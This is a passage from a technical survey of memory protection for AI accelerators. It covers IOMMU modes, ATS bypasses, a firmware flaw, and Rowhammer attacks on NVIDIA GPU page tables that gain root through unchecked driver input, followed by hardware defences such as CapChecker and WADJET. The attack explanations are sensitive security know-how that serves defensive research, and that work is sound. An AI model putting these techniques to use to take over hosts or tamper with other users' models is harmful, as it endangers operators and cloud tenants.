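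Their proposed fix adds one bit to each cache entry. When the kernel removes a mapping, it writes the address and the device's identity to a new register, and the IOMMU marks the matching entry as unusable. The slower work of discarding it can wait. On the emulated machine, with an emulated network card, the throughput was as follows:

| Configuration | Gigabits per second |
|---|---|
| No IOMMU | 5.52 |
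| Lazy | 4.73 |
| Proposed fix | 3.95 |
| Proposed fix with bounce buffers | 3.82 |
| Strict | 3.51 |
| Strict with bounce buffers | 3.47 |

The fix blocked the leak through old translations and was 12.7 per cent faster than strict mode. It was still about 16 per cent slower than lazy mode, and existing machines can't use it because it needs a change to the IOMMU. Some data still leaked because the two devices' buffers shared a page. Adding bounce buffers stopped that leak too.

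### Copying data instead of withdrawing access

Markuze and colleagues proposed a way around both problems in 2016. In their design, each device has a permanent set of shadow buffers, the only memory it can reach for ordinary transfers. The kernel copies data for the device into a shadow buffer, and copies data from the device out of one once the transfer has finished. No other data shares the buffers' pages, and the kernel never has to withdraw the device's access, so it avoids the slow cache removals.

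For small buffers, the extra copying takes less time than removing a translation from the cache. Copying a 1,500-byte packet took 0.11 microseconds in the tests, against 0.61 for removing a translation. The gap grew when 16 processor cores worked at once, because they had to queue for access to the IOMMU. With all 16 cores receiving data on a 40-gigabit-per-second link, shadow buffers were about five times as fast as strict mode. Compared with no protection, shadow buffers reduced throughput by between zero and about 25 per cent, with the largest loss when a single core handled all the traffic. They also increased processor use by up to 60 per cent in the 16-core tests.

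It's less clear how well this would suit an AI accelerator. Copying 140 gigabytes of model weights would be impractical, but for very large buffers Markuze and colleagues suggest copying only the parts at the beginning and end that fill less than a page, and mapping the rest directly in strict mode. For the 150,528-byte image, that would mean mapping 36 whole pages and copying the last 3,072 bytes. They argue that large transfers, such as those in GPU work, happen rarely enough for strict mode's overhead to be acceptable. That is plausible for loading a model, but their prototype left out the part for large buffers and they tested only networking. Rajapaksha and colleagues object that the overhead of copying becomes harder to accept as devices get faster.

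### Requests that skip the check

A PCIe feature called Address Translation Services (ATS) lets some devices store address translations themselves. The device gets a physical address from the IOMMU, keeps it and uses it in later requests. It marks those requests as already translated, and the IOMMU lets them through without another lookup. ATS is attractive for GPUs because they use so much memory that they quickly exhaust the IOMMU's own cache.

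With ATS on, a malicious device can mark any address as already translated, and the IOMMU will let the request through. Linux used to enable ATS for every device that advertised it, without checking whether the device should be trusted to mark addresses. Thunderclap exploited this on hardware that supported ATS and gained unrestricted access to memory, although the IOMMU was on and had no pages mapped for its device. FreeBSD and macOS did not support ATS, so the attack did not apply to them. When ATS is on, protection against a GPU depends partly on the GPU's own hardware and firmware.

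Traffic between two devices can bypass the IOMMU, which is on the route to main memory, because a PCIe switch can pass a request directly from one device to another. Markettos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a device used such requests to read what a user was typing. In a server with several GPUs, one GPU could in principle reach memory that another makes available over PCIe, whatever the kernel has put in the IOMMU's tables.

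A set of PCIe controls called Access Control Services (ACS) addresses both problems. These controls can make a switch reject requests that a device has marked as already translated, and send device-to-device traffic up to the IOMMU for checking. Linux did not block pre-translated requests by default when Markettos and colleagues tested it, perhaps for performance reasons. Operators of multi-GPU servers have a similar reason to leave ACS off, because GPUs that share a job exchange data constantly and routing that data through the IOMMU slows each exchange.

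### Before the operating system starts

The kernel can't set up page tables for devices until it is running. Until then, protection depends on the firmware that starts the machine. Microsoft says its Kernel DMA Protection covers only the period after Windows has loaded.

In December 2025, the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025) disclosed a failure at this stage. The firmware on some motherboards reported that DMA protection was active but had not set up the IOMMU properly. This let an attacker who could install a PCIe device read or change memory before the operating system's defences were ready. Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of the video game company Riot Games found the problem.

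ASRock, ASUS, GIGABYTE and MSI confirmed that the fault affected them. Six other companies on the list were unaffected, and it was unknown whether the remaining 14, including Dell, HP and Lenovo, were affected. Firmware updates correct the fault, although ASUS also tells its customers to change a setting to "Enable with Full Protection".

The attack requires physical access, so it is a minor risk in a locked data centre. The risk would be greater if an accelerator already in the machine had malicious firmware that survived a restart, because that device could act in the same gap. This is an inference, since the disclosed attack used an added device. The flaw also undermines a common way of checking a machine, because the firmware falsely reported to the operating system that protection was on.

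### Safe memory and safe contents

Even a perfect IOMMU, with a table for every application, byte-by-byte limits and instant removal of access, would leave some attacks open, because the kernel has to read memory that the device can write. Drivers and devices usually exchange commands, replies, addresses and lengths through shared queues in memory. Both sides need access to a queue for as long as the device is in use, so the kernel can't avoid the risk by unmapping it. If the driver uses a false length or position from the device without checking it, the driver may itself damage kernel memory, using the processor's permissions.

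Gal Beniamini demonstrated this on an iPhone by taking control of its Wi-Fi chip, which was behind an IOMMU of Apple's own design. According to Markettos and colleagues, the attack exploited the kernel code that handled a shared queue and used it to change the IOMMU's mappings. The chip wrote only to memory it had permission to use, and the kernel then gave it access to the rest. GPUBreach, a more recent attack on NVIDIA GPUs, also reaches the kernel by exploiting a driver that trusts memory the GPU is allowed to write to.

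A device can also change data after the kernel has inspected them if it still has write access. Markuze and colleagues give the example of a network card that alters a packet after it has passed the firewall. Strict mode prevents this for ordinary buffers if the driver unmaps them before the kernel inspects the data. For a shared queue, the driver has to work from a private copy, as it does when it checks command buffers.

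The IOMMU determines which memory an accelerator may touch, but whether what it writes there is safe depends on the code that reads it. Markettos and colleagues point out that the kernel's system calls have been attacked and tested for decades, while driver authors have mostly assumed that the hardware can be trusted. An accelerator's driver is a particularly large target because it manages memory, schedules jobs and exchanges messages with firmware.

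## What happens when a GPU's own page tables are corrupted

A GPU's own page tables determine which parts of the GPU's memory a program running on it can use, and which parts of the host's memory the program can request. Four studies from 2026 showed that a program with no special privileges can corrupt these tables through a physical weakness in memory chips, then use them to take over the host. One attack worked even with the IOMMU on, and a later one also overcame the error correction NVIDIA had recommended as a defence.

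### The field that separates GPU memory from host memory

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that each process using an NVIDIA GPU has its own virtual addresses and page tables. The kernel driver fills in the tables, and a memory management unit on the GPU applies them to the process's requests. Separate tables give better protection than the single shared table that the attacks in *Speed Kills* exploited.

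Each entry in a page table has a page number, some permission bits and a two-bit field called the aperture, which specifies which memory the page number refers to. Two of the aperture's four values mean the GPU's own memory, and the other two mean the host's. A GPU program can therefore use an input buffer in host memory much as it uses data in the GPU's own memory.

If the aperture indicates GPU memory, the request never leaves the card, so the IOMMU does not check it. If the aperture indicates host memory, the GPU sends the request over PCIe. With the IOMMU off, the page number refers to a physical page of host memory, and nothing else checks the request. With the IOMMU on and translating, the page number is a device address, which the IOMMU checks as it would for any other device.

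The page tables are in the GPU's memory, alongside the data of the programs they restrict. The driver doesn't give programs access to the tables, so a program can't change them by writing to them.

### Changing memory without writing to it

Rowhammer is a fault in DRAM, the type of chip used for both main memory and GPU memory. DRAM stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells form rows. Reading a row slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If a program reads the same row often enough, cells in a neighbouring row lose so much charge that their bits flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

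The chip regularly refreshes every row to restore its charge. In GDDR6, a common type of GPU memory, it does this every 32 milliseconds, so repeated accesses have to flip a bit within that time. This has become easier as manufacturers pack cells more tightly. *GDDRHammer*, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, reports that flipping a bit took about 139,000 accesses on older DDR3 chips but only 4,800 on some LPDDR4 chips. Newer chips try to detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around this defence.

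In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads only its own memory, and the GPU's memory management unit correctly approves each read. But the reads flip bits in a row that the program never addressed. Page tables can't prevent this because they control which addresses a program uses, and they rely on memory to keep the values that the kernel wrote.

*GPUHammer* (2025), by Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar, demonstrated the first successful Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU. The attack flipped eight bits on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6. Hu and colleagues say the search took roughly 30 hours. The flips could corrupt the weights of another user's AI model and make it much less accurate, but they gave the attacker no access to anything. NVIDIA responded by urging customers to turn on error correction (The Hacker News, *gpuhammer new rowhammer attack variant*,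 2025).

### From one flipped bit to the host's memory

The 2026 attacks targeted page tables instead of weights. Suppose an attacker's GPU program has a page table entry that points to page 900 of the GPU's memory, which holds the program's own data. In binary, 900 is 1110000100. If the bit worth 64 flips from 0 to 1, the entry points to page 964. If page 964 holds part of the program's page table, the program can edit its own permissions as if they were ordinary data.

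Once a flipped bit gives the program access to a page table, the program needs no more flips. It can write an entry for any page of GPU memory, and it can set the aperture bits in that entry to make the page number refer to the host's memory instead. The flipped bit doesn't have to be in the aperture field, because the program can change that field itself.

A flip is useful for this only if it hits certain bits of a table entry. Hu and colleagues found that 9.2 per cent of the flips they observed were usable, so the number of flips an attack can produce matters a great deal. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared results for the RTX A6000 in *GPUThor*. GPUHammer had produced 16 flips per gigabyte, GPUBreach 45 and GDDRHammer 758. GPUThor produced 114,488 with error correction off.

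The fourth study, *GeForge* by Wan, Guo and colleagues, attacked the RTX 3060, a widely used desktop card, and the A6000. It caused 1,171 bit flips on the 3060 and 202 on the A6000, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). GeForge also corrupts a different structure. In NVIDIA's multi-level tables, it changes an entry in the last page directory, which points to the page tables, so that the GPU uses a forged table instead of the real one.

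| Attack and team | GPU | Structure corrupted | IOMMU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer (University of North Carolina and others) | RTX A6000 | Page table entry | Off | Read and write access to all GPU and host memory |
| GeForge (Clemson, Purdue and others) | RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 | Page directory entry | Off | The same access, used to gain full administrator rights |
| GPUBreach (University of Toronto) | RTX A6000 | Page table entry | On | Access to all GPU memory, then full administrator rights on the host |
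| GPUThor, using errors the GPU detected (University of Toronto) | RTX A6000 with error correction | Page table entry | Off | Full administrator rights on the host |
| GPUThor, using an error the GPU missed (University of Toronto) | RTX A6000 with error correction | Page table entry | On | Full administrator rights on the host |

The GDDRHammer paper reports that the attack can read and write all of the host's memory, though accounts of it differ on this. In the test, an ordinary program on the CPU placed a secret in host memory, and the attacker's GPU program read and overwrote it. Over 100 trials, flipping the bit and gaining access took an average of 63.2 seconds, not counting the earlier search for a usable flip. The victim program printed the secret's address to make checking easier. A real attacker would have to find the secret, but could search all of host memory for it.

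*GPUThor* notes that both GDDRHammer and GeForge need the IOMMU to be off to achieve that result. Schneier on Security notes that BIOS settings disable it by default, and Lin and colleagues describe having it off as common on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux.

### Damage that stays on the card

An IOMMU can't protect the GPU's own memory, where AI models and their working data are mostly stored. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues carried out several attacks that never touched the host's memory.

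In one attack, the victim used an NVIDIA cryptography library that keeps secret keys in GPU memory for a fraction of a millisecond. The attacker's program took turns on the GPU with the victim's and recovered the full key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges. That rate is low, but a server may perform thousands of exchanges. The researchers also copied a language model's weights from a running server.

Another attack changed the software that models run on. Many AI programs use cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, and the GPU keeps the library's instructions in its memory. The researchers replaced a single instruction. The accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from between 57 and 80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, roughly the rate of random guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. Running time changed by less than 7 per cent. An operator would not detect the attack by checking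 the model's weights, because it left them intact.

### Why GPUBreach worked with the IOMMU on

With the IOMMU on, GPUBreach's program could reach only the host memory that the kernel had mapped for the GPU. That memory included buffers that the GPU uses to send messages and fault reports to the kernel driver. Normally, only privileged parts of the GPU write to these buffers, such as the GPU System Processor, which runs NVIDIA's firmware, and the GPU's memory management unit. But the IOMMU had given access to the GPU as a whole, so it could not block a forged message from a user's program.

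The driver had no defence against forged messages either. Each message includes a count of its pieces, and the driver copied that many into a private, fixed-size buffer without checking that they would fit. With a false count, the copy ran past the end of the buffer and overwrote other kernel data, including addresses that the driver would later write to. This let the attacker change four bytes anywhere in kernel memory, which was enough to give their process the rights of root, the Linux administrator account.

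The failed check was therefore in the driver. The IOMMU correctly allowed the GPU to write to a shared buffer, and the driver then used its own access to kernel memory on the attacker's behalf, making it another confused deputy. Working from a private copy of a message only helps if the driver checks the copy's contents, and here the driver relied on an unchecked number to make the copy.

Root can change or disable the controls that the operating system enforces, including any used to stop a workload. Lin and colleagues found that the kernel stayed stable after the attack. The GPU needed a reset, but by then the attacker's process already had its new rights on the host.

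The faulty count was one of dozens of cases in which the driver used data from the GPU without checking it. Some of the code contained checks, but these were for debugging, and the compiler leaves them out of the released version. The attack worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. The attacker also had to know where the kernel keeps certain data. Rowhammer does not reveal this, so the researchers assumed that a separate information leak would.

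The proposed fix is for the driver to treat everything the GPU writes as untrusted and check each value before using it. NVIDIA could do this in software, without new memory chips. It would close this route from the GPU to the kernel, but the attacks on keys, weights and GPU code would still work.

### What error correction stops

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores a few extra bits with each block of data, which the GPU calculates from the data. When the GPU reads the block, it repeats the calculation and compares the results. If one bit has flipped, the mismatch shows which one, and the GPU repairs it. If two have flipped, the GPU detects the error but can't repair it. Three flips can produce the same mismatch as a single flip somewhere else, in which case the GPU flips a fourth bit that was correct and reports that it repaired the error.

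Lin and colleagues infer from their tests that the NVIDIA cards in *GPUThor* use one extra byte for error-correcting code (ECC) for every 16 bytes of data. ECC takes up 6.25 per cent of the memory, or 3 gigabytes on an A6000, and slows some programs by up to 10 per cent. It was enough to stop the earlier attacks because they caused so few bit flips that two rarely fell in the same 16 bytes.

GPUThor produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. With ECC off, the researchers found 387 places where two flips fell within the same 16 bytes and two places, both on the A5000, where three did.

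The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the attack gained root on all four cards with ECC enabled. The paper supports this only for the A6000. The other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that gave customers no way to enable ECC, so the researchers could not test the attack against ECC on those cards.

On the A6000, the researchers ran the attack with ECC on across four banks (separate sections of memory) and recorded 94 errors that the GPU detected but could not repair, and one that it did not detect. The detected errors occurred about once an hour on average, and each one stopped every program on the GPU and forced a reset. Using a published recovery time of 0.3 hours for a cloud machine, the researchers calculated that an attacker could keep the machine out of service for about 5.5 hours a day. After nine such errors in one bank,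 which took less than 18 hours, the card marked itself as eligible for replacement.

Errors that ECC detects can also lead to a takeover, because the GPU does not stop at once. Lin and colleagues found that programs on the GPU keep running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects the error, and during that time they can use the corrupted table entry. The final steps of the attack take less than 1 millisecond. Every program on the GPU then stops, including the attacker's, but the attacker's process on the host already has root access. This version worked only with the IOMMU off, because 10 milliseconds was too short to apply GPUBreach's attack on the driver directly.

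The single missed error was more useful to an attacker because the GPU treated three bit flips as one repairable error and kept running, so the attack had no time limit. The researchers reused GPUBreach's route through the driver and gained root with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

ECC made the attack much slower. With ECC off, GPUThor's complete attack took 0.6 to 1.2 minutes, depending on the card. With ECC on, the researchers needed about four days to find suitable flips on the A6000, and then less than two minutes to gain control of the memory. Only 26 of the 94 detected errors were in usable positions, though the one that ECC missed was too. The positions differ from card to card, so an attacker who rents GPU time would probably need to use the same card for days. This is a real obstacle in a cloud that moves customers between machines, but a small one for an attacker who has a long lease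 or already has a program running on a company's workstation.

Four days of attack would also leave traces in the GPU's count of corrected errors, which an administrator can monitor. A sudden rise may indicate Rowhammer, but the count becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops rising. The GPU also counts a triple flip as an ordinary successful repair.

### How NVIDIA and the cloud providers responded

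The GPUBreach researchers reported their attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. NVIDIA replied that it might update its existing Rowhammer notice. Google paid the researchers a $600 bounty. Hu and colleagues also reported GDDRHammer to NVIDIA, which again suggested turning on ECC.

GPUThor showed that this advice was inadequate. The researchers informed NVIDIA and the three cloud companies in April 2026, and NVIDIA asked the researchers to keep the findings private until 25 August. NVIDIA published new guidance that month, which OSG (2026), a network of research computing centres, summarised for its members. NVIDIA now recommends using ECC with an active IOMMU, and says that ECC alone is not a complete defence. It also advises operators to monitor memory errors, review how users share GPUs, and choose data-centre products when they need higher assurance.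 A driver update alone does not fully solve the problem.

According to OSG's summary, NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route to control of the host. It blocks that route for GDDRHammer, GeForge and the version of GPUThor that uses detected errors. GPUBreach and the other version of GPUThor gained root even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU would be a much stronger defence if the driver checked the data it receives from the GPU.

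Cloud customers can't always turn ECC on. GPUBreach found two providers that offered A4000 and A6000 cards with ECC off by default. The provider used in the GPUThor tests did not let customers enable it, and the researchers notified that provider. Providers have a commercial reason to leave ECC off, since it reduces the memory and speed they can sell, but customers bear much of the risk.

More lasting fixes need changes to drivers or hardware. A driver could keep page tables physically far from ordinary programs' data, so that programs can't attack them from neighbouring rows. Hardware could attach a cryptographic code to each table entry and reject any entry whose code doesn't match, which would stop the takeover even if bits still flipped. Memory makers could also build chips that count accesses to each row and refresh its neighbours before their bits flip. Better error correction would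 help against larger groups of flips, but it would use more memory and bandwidth.

### Whether this applies to large training systems

These studies produced bit flips only on cards that use GDDR6 memory. Large AI training systems mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which places stacks of memory chips beside the processor. No one has yet publicly demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on a GPU with HBM.

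There is little direct evidence about HBM cards. Lin and colleagues ran GPUThor on one, NVIDIA's A30, and found no bit flips in the gigabyte they tested. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA says it saw none on cards with HBM2e, a later version. The GDDRHammer and GeForge teams say in their Q&A page, *GPU Memory Exploits*, that their attacks do not currently affect the A100 and H100, two GPUs widely used for training. They suggest that error correction inside the memory chips probably hides single flips, but warn that future attacks might get past it by causing several flips at once.

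Failing to find flips doesn't prove that a chip is safe. GPUHammer found only eight flips on the A6000 in 2025, and a year later GPUThor found more than 100,000 per gigabyte on the same model. Hu and colleagues cite research that found Rowhammer in HBM2 chips, so the effect is not confined to GDDR6. But not all GDDR6 cards are vulnerable to the known methods. GPUThor caused no flips on the A10 or on several newer cards. The researchers suggest that these cards may have different built-in defences or may not be vulnerable at all.

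Unlike the workstation cards, server GPUs from the A100 onwards can confine a detected memory error to the program that caused it, which makes it harder to crash other users' work. Lin and colleagues point out that these GPUs still can't reliably detect three bit flips in one block, so the takeover would work there too if an attacker could produce them. They have not demonstrated this on an A100.

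The weakness in the driver may be a more immediate concern for these systems. GPUBreach reports that its attack on the driver does not depend on the GPU model. The attack worked with simulated flips on two more cards, a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, where the researchers had found no Rowhammer flips. Neither card uses HBM, so the researchers have not shown that the attack works on the GPUs in large training systems. But on an HBM system with the same driver flaws, an attacker who gained control of the GPU's page tables another way, such as through a firmware bug, could probably take the same route to the host.

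## Memory checks designed for accelerators

GPUBreach got past a working IOMMU because the IOMMU's permission covered the whole GPU. On chips that support it, a PASID can limit a permission to one application, but the permission still covers whole pages. Many small accelerators have no IOMMU. Several research groups have designed hardware that connects each request to the task that caused it. The hardware makes this connection at or near the accelerator, whereas on-demand validation, the defence Danduri and Machiry proposed, relies on the processor to make it. These hardware designs differ in what they check and whose software they trust to set the rules.

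### One request through a capability check

A capability is a memory address with limits that hardware enforces. CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions), a set of processor extensions, uses capabilities in place of ordinary addresses. On a 64-bit processor, each capability takes 128 bits, which hold the address, the bounds of the memory it can reach and permissions such as reading and writing. A separate tag bit shows that the capability is genuine, and ordinary writes to memory can't set that bit. Software can derive a narrower capability from one it has, but not a wider one.

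Existing accelerators use bare addresses, so adding one to a CHERI machine would undermine CHERI's memory protection. The accelerator could read memory that no capability covers, or alter a capability in memory to give a program wider access. *Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Cheng, Markettos and colleagues, 2025) proposes CapChecker, a component that sits between the accelerators and main memory and requires no changes to the accelerators. When an application starts a task, the driver allocates the task's buffers, and the processor sends a capability for each buffer to a table inside CapChecker that the accelerator cannot access.

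Suppose the photo editor from the earlier example runs a task on a 150,528-byte picture that starts at the beginning of physical page 900. Its capability has a base of 3,686,400, a length of 150,528 and permission to read but not write. An address is in range if it is at least the base and less than the base plus the length, which is 3,836,928. CapChecker uses the task and buffer numbers to find the capability, confirms that its tag is valid and compares it with the request:

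| Photo editor's request | Comparison with the capability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read address 3,686,420 | In range, and reading is permitted | Allowed |
| Write to address 3,686,420 | In range, but writing is not permitted | Refused |
| Read address 3,837,000 | Just past the end of the picture | Refused |
| Read address 5,324,800 (the private message, in page 1,300) | Far out of range | Refused |

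An IOMMU would have allowed the read at 3,837,000, because that address is in the last page of the picture's buffer. When CapChecker refuses a request, it stops the request from reaching memory and sets a flag that the processor can see. The driver then ends the task, clears its buffers and reports the error to the application. CapChecker also clears the tag on any capability that an accelerator overwrites, so the accelerator can't forge one.

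How precisely CapChecker can check a request depends on the accelerator's wiring. If each buffer has its own port, CapChecker uses the port to determine which capability applies. If every request leaves through one port, the driver puts a buffer number in the top 8 bits of each address it gives the accelerator. A malicious task that computes its own addresses could change those bits and use one of its buffers in place of another. It still couldn't reach another task's memory, because CapChecker identifies the task by where the request came from.

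Cheng and colleagues assume that the kernel and driver, which set the rules, are trustworthy. CapChecker would therefore stop the photo editor from reading the message, but it would not stop an attacker who controlled the kernel. The design also leaves out GPUs and TPUs because they can manage memory as they run, whereas CapChecker needs the processor to allocate every buffer.

### Tiles, scratch memory and the on-chip network

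An NPU's DMA engine splits each request for data into small packets, typically 64 bytes each, and an IOMMU checks every packet. *sNPU* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2024) puts the check before the DMA engine instead. NPUs divide large matrices into blocks called tiles. One set of registers translates the addresses of the current tiles, and another records which ranges of memory the NPU may read or write. A 4,096-byte request then needs one check instead of 64.

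Checks on main memory requests don't cover the scratchpad, fast on-chip memory where an NPU keeps inputs, weights and intermediate results. Reads from the scratchpad never leave the accelerator, so neither an IOMMU nor CapChecker can block them. Feng and colleagues cite LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability that let one program recover data another had left in an accelerator's local memory. It affected GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination, and an attacker could use it to eavesdrop on another user's conversation with a language model.

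sNPU labels each line of the scratchpad as protected or ordinary. In a core's own scratchpad, the core can't read a line whose label differs from its own. It can overwrite the line, but that destroys the old contents and changes the label. Where several cores share a scratchpad, ordinary cores can neither read nor write protected lines. The obvious alternative is to save and clear the scratchpad whenever the NPU changes task, but doing this after every tile slowed the test workloads by about 25 per cent.

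NPU cores also send results directly to each other over an on-chip network. In sNPU, each message starts with the sender's label, and an ordinary core rejects messages from a protected one. A small piece of trusted software, the monitor, also checks which cores the driver has assigned to a protected task. If the task requires a two-by-two block but the driver assigns a row of four, the task's data could reach two cores outside the required block.

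The monitor sets the memory rules for protected tasks, so their security doesn't depend on the NPU driver. This means less code has to be correct. The monitor has 12,854 lines, while the driver for NVDLA, the open accelerator design, has 631,063.

However, the labels distinguish only two groups. The photo editor and the messaging program would probably both be ordinary tasks, which the monitor does not check, so they would still rely on the driver to protect them from each other. Longer labels would allow more groups but use more on-chip memory.

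### RISC-V's memory rules for devices

RISC-V, an open processor standard, has a simpler approach for chips where an IOMMU is impractical. Its processors can already restrict their own memory requests with physical memory protection, a short list of address ranges and permissions. IOPMP applies the same kind of check to requests from devices. The IOPMP Task Group, which is writing the specification, warns that without such a control "a hacked OS would use a DMA to access anything". Security software, typically running in the processor's most privileged mode, sets the rules so that a compromised operating system can't change them.

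IOPMP can protect memory byte by byte and does not translate addresses. Its hardware has to compare each request with all the rules at once, which takes a lot of chip area and power. Cheng and colleagues report that this may limit a device to fewer than 20 regions. A job on Arm's Ethos-U NPU uses up to eight regions, so that limit could allow one or two such jobs, but not dozens of applications.

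The rules apply to groups of devices. To separate two tasks on one NPU, the chip would have to give each task its own identity, or the security software would have to change the rules between tasks.

Lattice Semiconductor's *RISC-V AHB-L I/O Physical Memory Protection (IOPMP) IP Core* describes a version already on the market, a ready-made block that chip designers can add to keep a DMA controller out of memory that the processor may use. But RISC-V International's *RISC-V Ratified Specifications Library*, whose newest entry dates from June 2026, includes a specification for IOMMUs but not one for IOPMP. Until there is a final standard, blocks from different vendors may behave differently.

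### Taking turns on one NPU

A system can also protect a task by giving it sole use of the NPU for a short time. Arm's TrustZone, which is common on phones, divides a machine into a secure world and a normal world. The operating system and most apps run in the normal world, and hardware keeps them out of the secure world's memory. Phones usually assign the NPU to the normal world permanently, so a language model in the secure world has to run on the CPU, which is much slower.

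Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, let the two worlds take turns. Before a protected job starts, a small driver in the secure world takes three steps:

1. It blocks the normal world from the NPU's control registers and redirects the NPU's interrupts to the secure world.
2. It waits for any ordinary job to finish.
3. It gives the NPU access to the protected model's memory.

If the driver opened the memory before the ordinary job had finished, that job could read the model. The normal world's driver still schedules the work, so the secure driver uses sequence numbers to check that nobody has repeated or reordered the protected jobs. Leaving scheduling and power management to the normal world's driver keeps the secure driver to about 1,000 lines, compared with an estimated 60,000 for the full driver and the code it depends on.

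*FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a monitor that runs beneath the operating system. During a protected job, the monitor hides the NPU's registers from the operating system and limits the NPU's page table to protected memory. It also intercepts changes to IOMMU settings. The existing NPU driver still runs the device, but inside a sandbox that the operating system can't alter.

FlexServe can protect scattered pages, while TrustZone's own memory protection needs a few large, continuous regions. On a busy device, allocating 8 gigabytes took 0.57 seconds with FlexServe and 6.44 seconds with continuous memory. But FlexServe requires the processor to consult an extra set of page tables. Wang and colleagues rejected that approach after finding that it slowed ordinary applications by 2 per cent on average and 9.8 per cent at worst. Wu and colleagues reduce the slowdown by turning the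 extra tables off when no protected task is active. Turning them back on takes about 3 milliseconds.

Both systems protect a language model from the rest of the machine, but neither protects ordinary applications from each other. The operating system can still refuse to give the protected model time on the NPU, a case both papers treat as outside their scope. An operator could therefore stop the model without being able to read it.

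### Approving a whole job

A memory check can confirm that a job stays within its buffers, but not that anyone approved the job. A compromised driver could send an accelerator a different job that uses only permitted memory, or repeat an old one. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) addresses this with a hardware gate on the only route from the processor to the accelerator's control registers.

In the test system, a job is a list of 12 register writes. They give the addresses of the input, weights and output, the sizes of the matrices, some control settings and finally the command to start. A separate circuit board, called the authority, encrypts the list and adds a sequence number and a code that reveals any change. The gate holds the whole job until it has checked the code and confirmed that the sequence number is higher than any it has accepted before. It then records the number as used and writes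 to the registers itself.

Checking each write separately would not be enough, because software could combine parts of two approved jobs. El-Hadedy tested this in a software model, and the accelerator started with unapproved settings in 8,000 of 11,000 attempts. The whole-job check blocked all of them. In hardware tests with a small language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones. A formal proof covers the gate's release logic for every possible input, though it treats the encryption circuit as a separate component.

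The gate's security doesn't depend on the operating system or the driver, but trusted software must load its secret key at startup. The rest of the platform must also prevent untrusted software from resetting or reconfiguring the gate, because a reset erases its key and its record of past jobs. Once a job starts, the gate doesn't monitor the accelerator's memory requests, and it can't detect changes to the data in the buffers.

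The design could also be used to stop a workload. Judging from how the gate works, if the authority stopped approving jobs, the accelerator would stop after finishing the current job and any others already approved. Typical jobs in the tests took 0.72 or 2.09 milliseconds. El-Hadedy did not test the design as a kill switch.

### Whether the checks slow the chip down

An AI accelerator depends on fast access to memory, so checking every request could slow it down. Feng and colleagues found that an IOMMU slowed their NPU by nearly 20 per cent when the IOMMU's cache held four translations, and by nearly 10 per cent when it held 32. sNPU's check caused no measurable slowdown and needed about 5 per cent as many translation lookups as the IOMMU.

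Even an ordinary IOMMU can be fast with enough cache. *Evaluating IOMMU-Based Shared Virtual Addressing for RISC-V Embedded Heterogeneous SoCs* (2025) reports that address translation took between 4.2 and 17.6 per cent of an accelerator's running time for matrix multiplication. Adding a large cache shared with the rest of the chip reduced this to between 0.4 and 0.7 per cent.

The other designs also have low overheads. Three of the research teams built their hardware on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure:

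| Design | Who sets the rules | Added time | Added hardware | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapChecker | Kernel and driver | 1.4% on average | About 15% more circuit area | Simulation for time, FPGA design for area |
| sNPU | Monitor, for protected tasks | None measurable | About 1% more on-chip memory | FPGA prototype and FPGA-based simulation |
| TZ-LLM | Secure operating system and small driver | Up to 3.8% for other NPU programs and 3.0% for the language model | None | Prototype software on a development board |
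| FlexServe | Monitor beneath the operating system | 3.0% slower text generation on average | None | Prototype software on a development board |
| WADJET | Separate authority | About 10 microseconds per job, or 0.5–1.4% | 7.45% of the FPGA's basic logic units | FPGA prototype |

These figures leave out some delays. TZ-LLM's protected model took 5 to 28 per cent longer to produce its first token than an unprotected model that was also loaded from storage, mainly because the system had to allocate memory and decrypt the model. El-Hadedy did not measure how long the authority takes to approve and deliver a job. CapChecker made one molecular dynamics test take 30 per cent longer, but the test took only 3,863 clock cycles without it.

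None of these teams tested a data-centre GPU, so the results are stronger evidence against the objection for small chips than for large ones. sNPU's test system had a memory bandwidth of 16 gigabytes a second, about one five-hundredth of the B200's. CapChecker's test system also had limited bandwidth, so its accelerators often had to wait for memory anyway, which may have hidden some of the delay from the checks.

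The capability approach may still work with larger models. An IOMMU needs about 34 million entries to map a 140-gigabyte model with 4-kilobyte pages, or about 67,000 with 2-megabyte pages. CapChecker needs one entry per buffer, whatever the buffer's size. Its prototype holds 256 entries, which was enough for every program tested.

### Translation caches that accelerators share

Chips with several accelerators often save space and time by sharing a cache of address translations. *Supporting Address Translation for Accelerator-Centric Architectures* (2017) proposed a small private cache for each accelerator and a larger one shared by all of them. Accelerators working on neighbouring tiles often need the same page, so one lookup can serve several accelerators.

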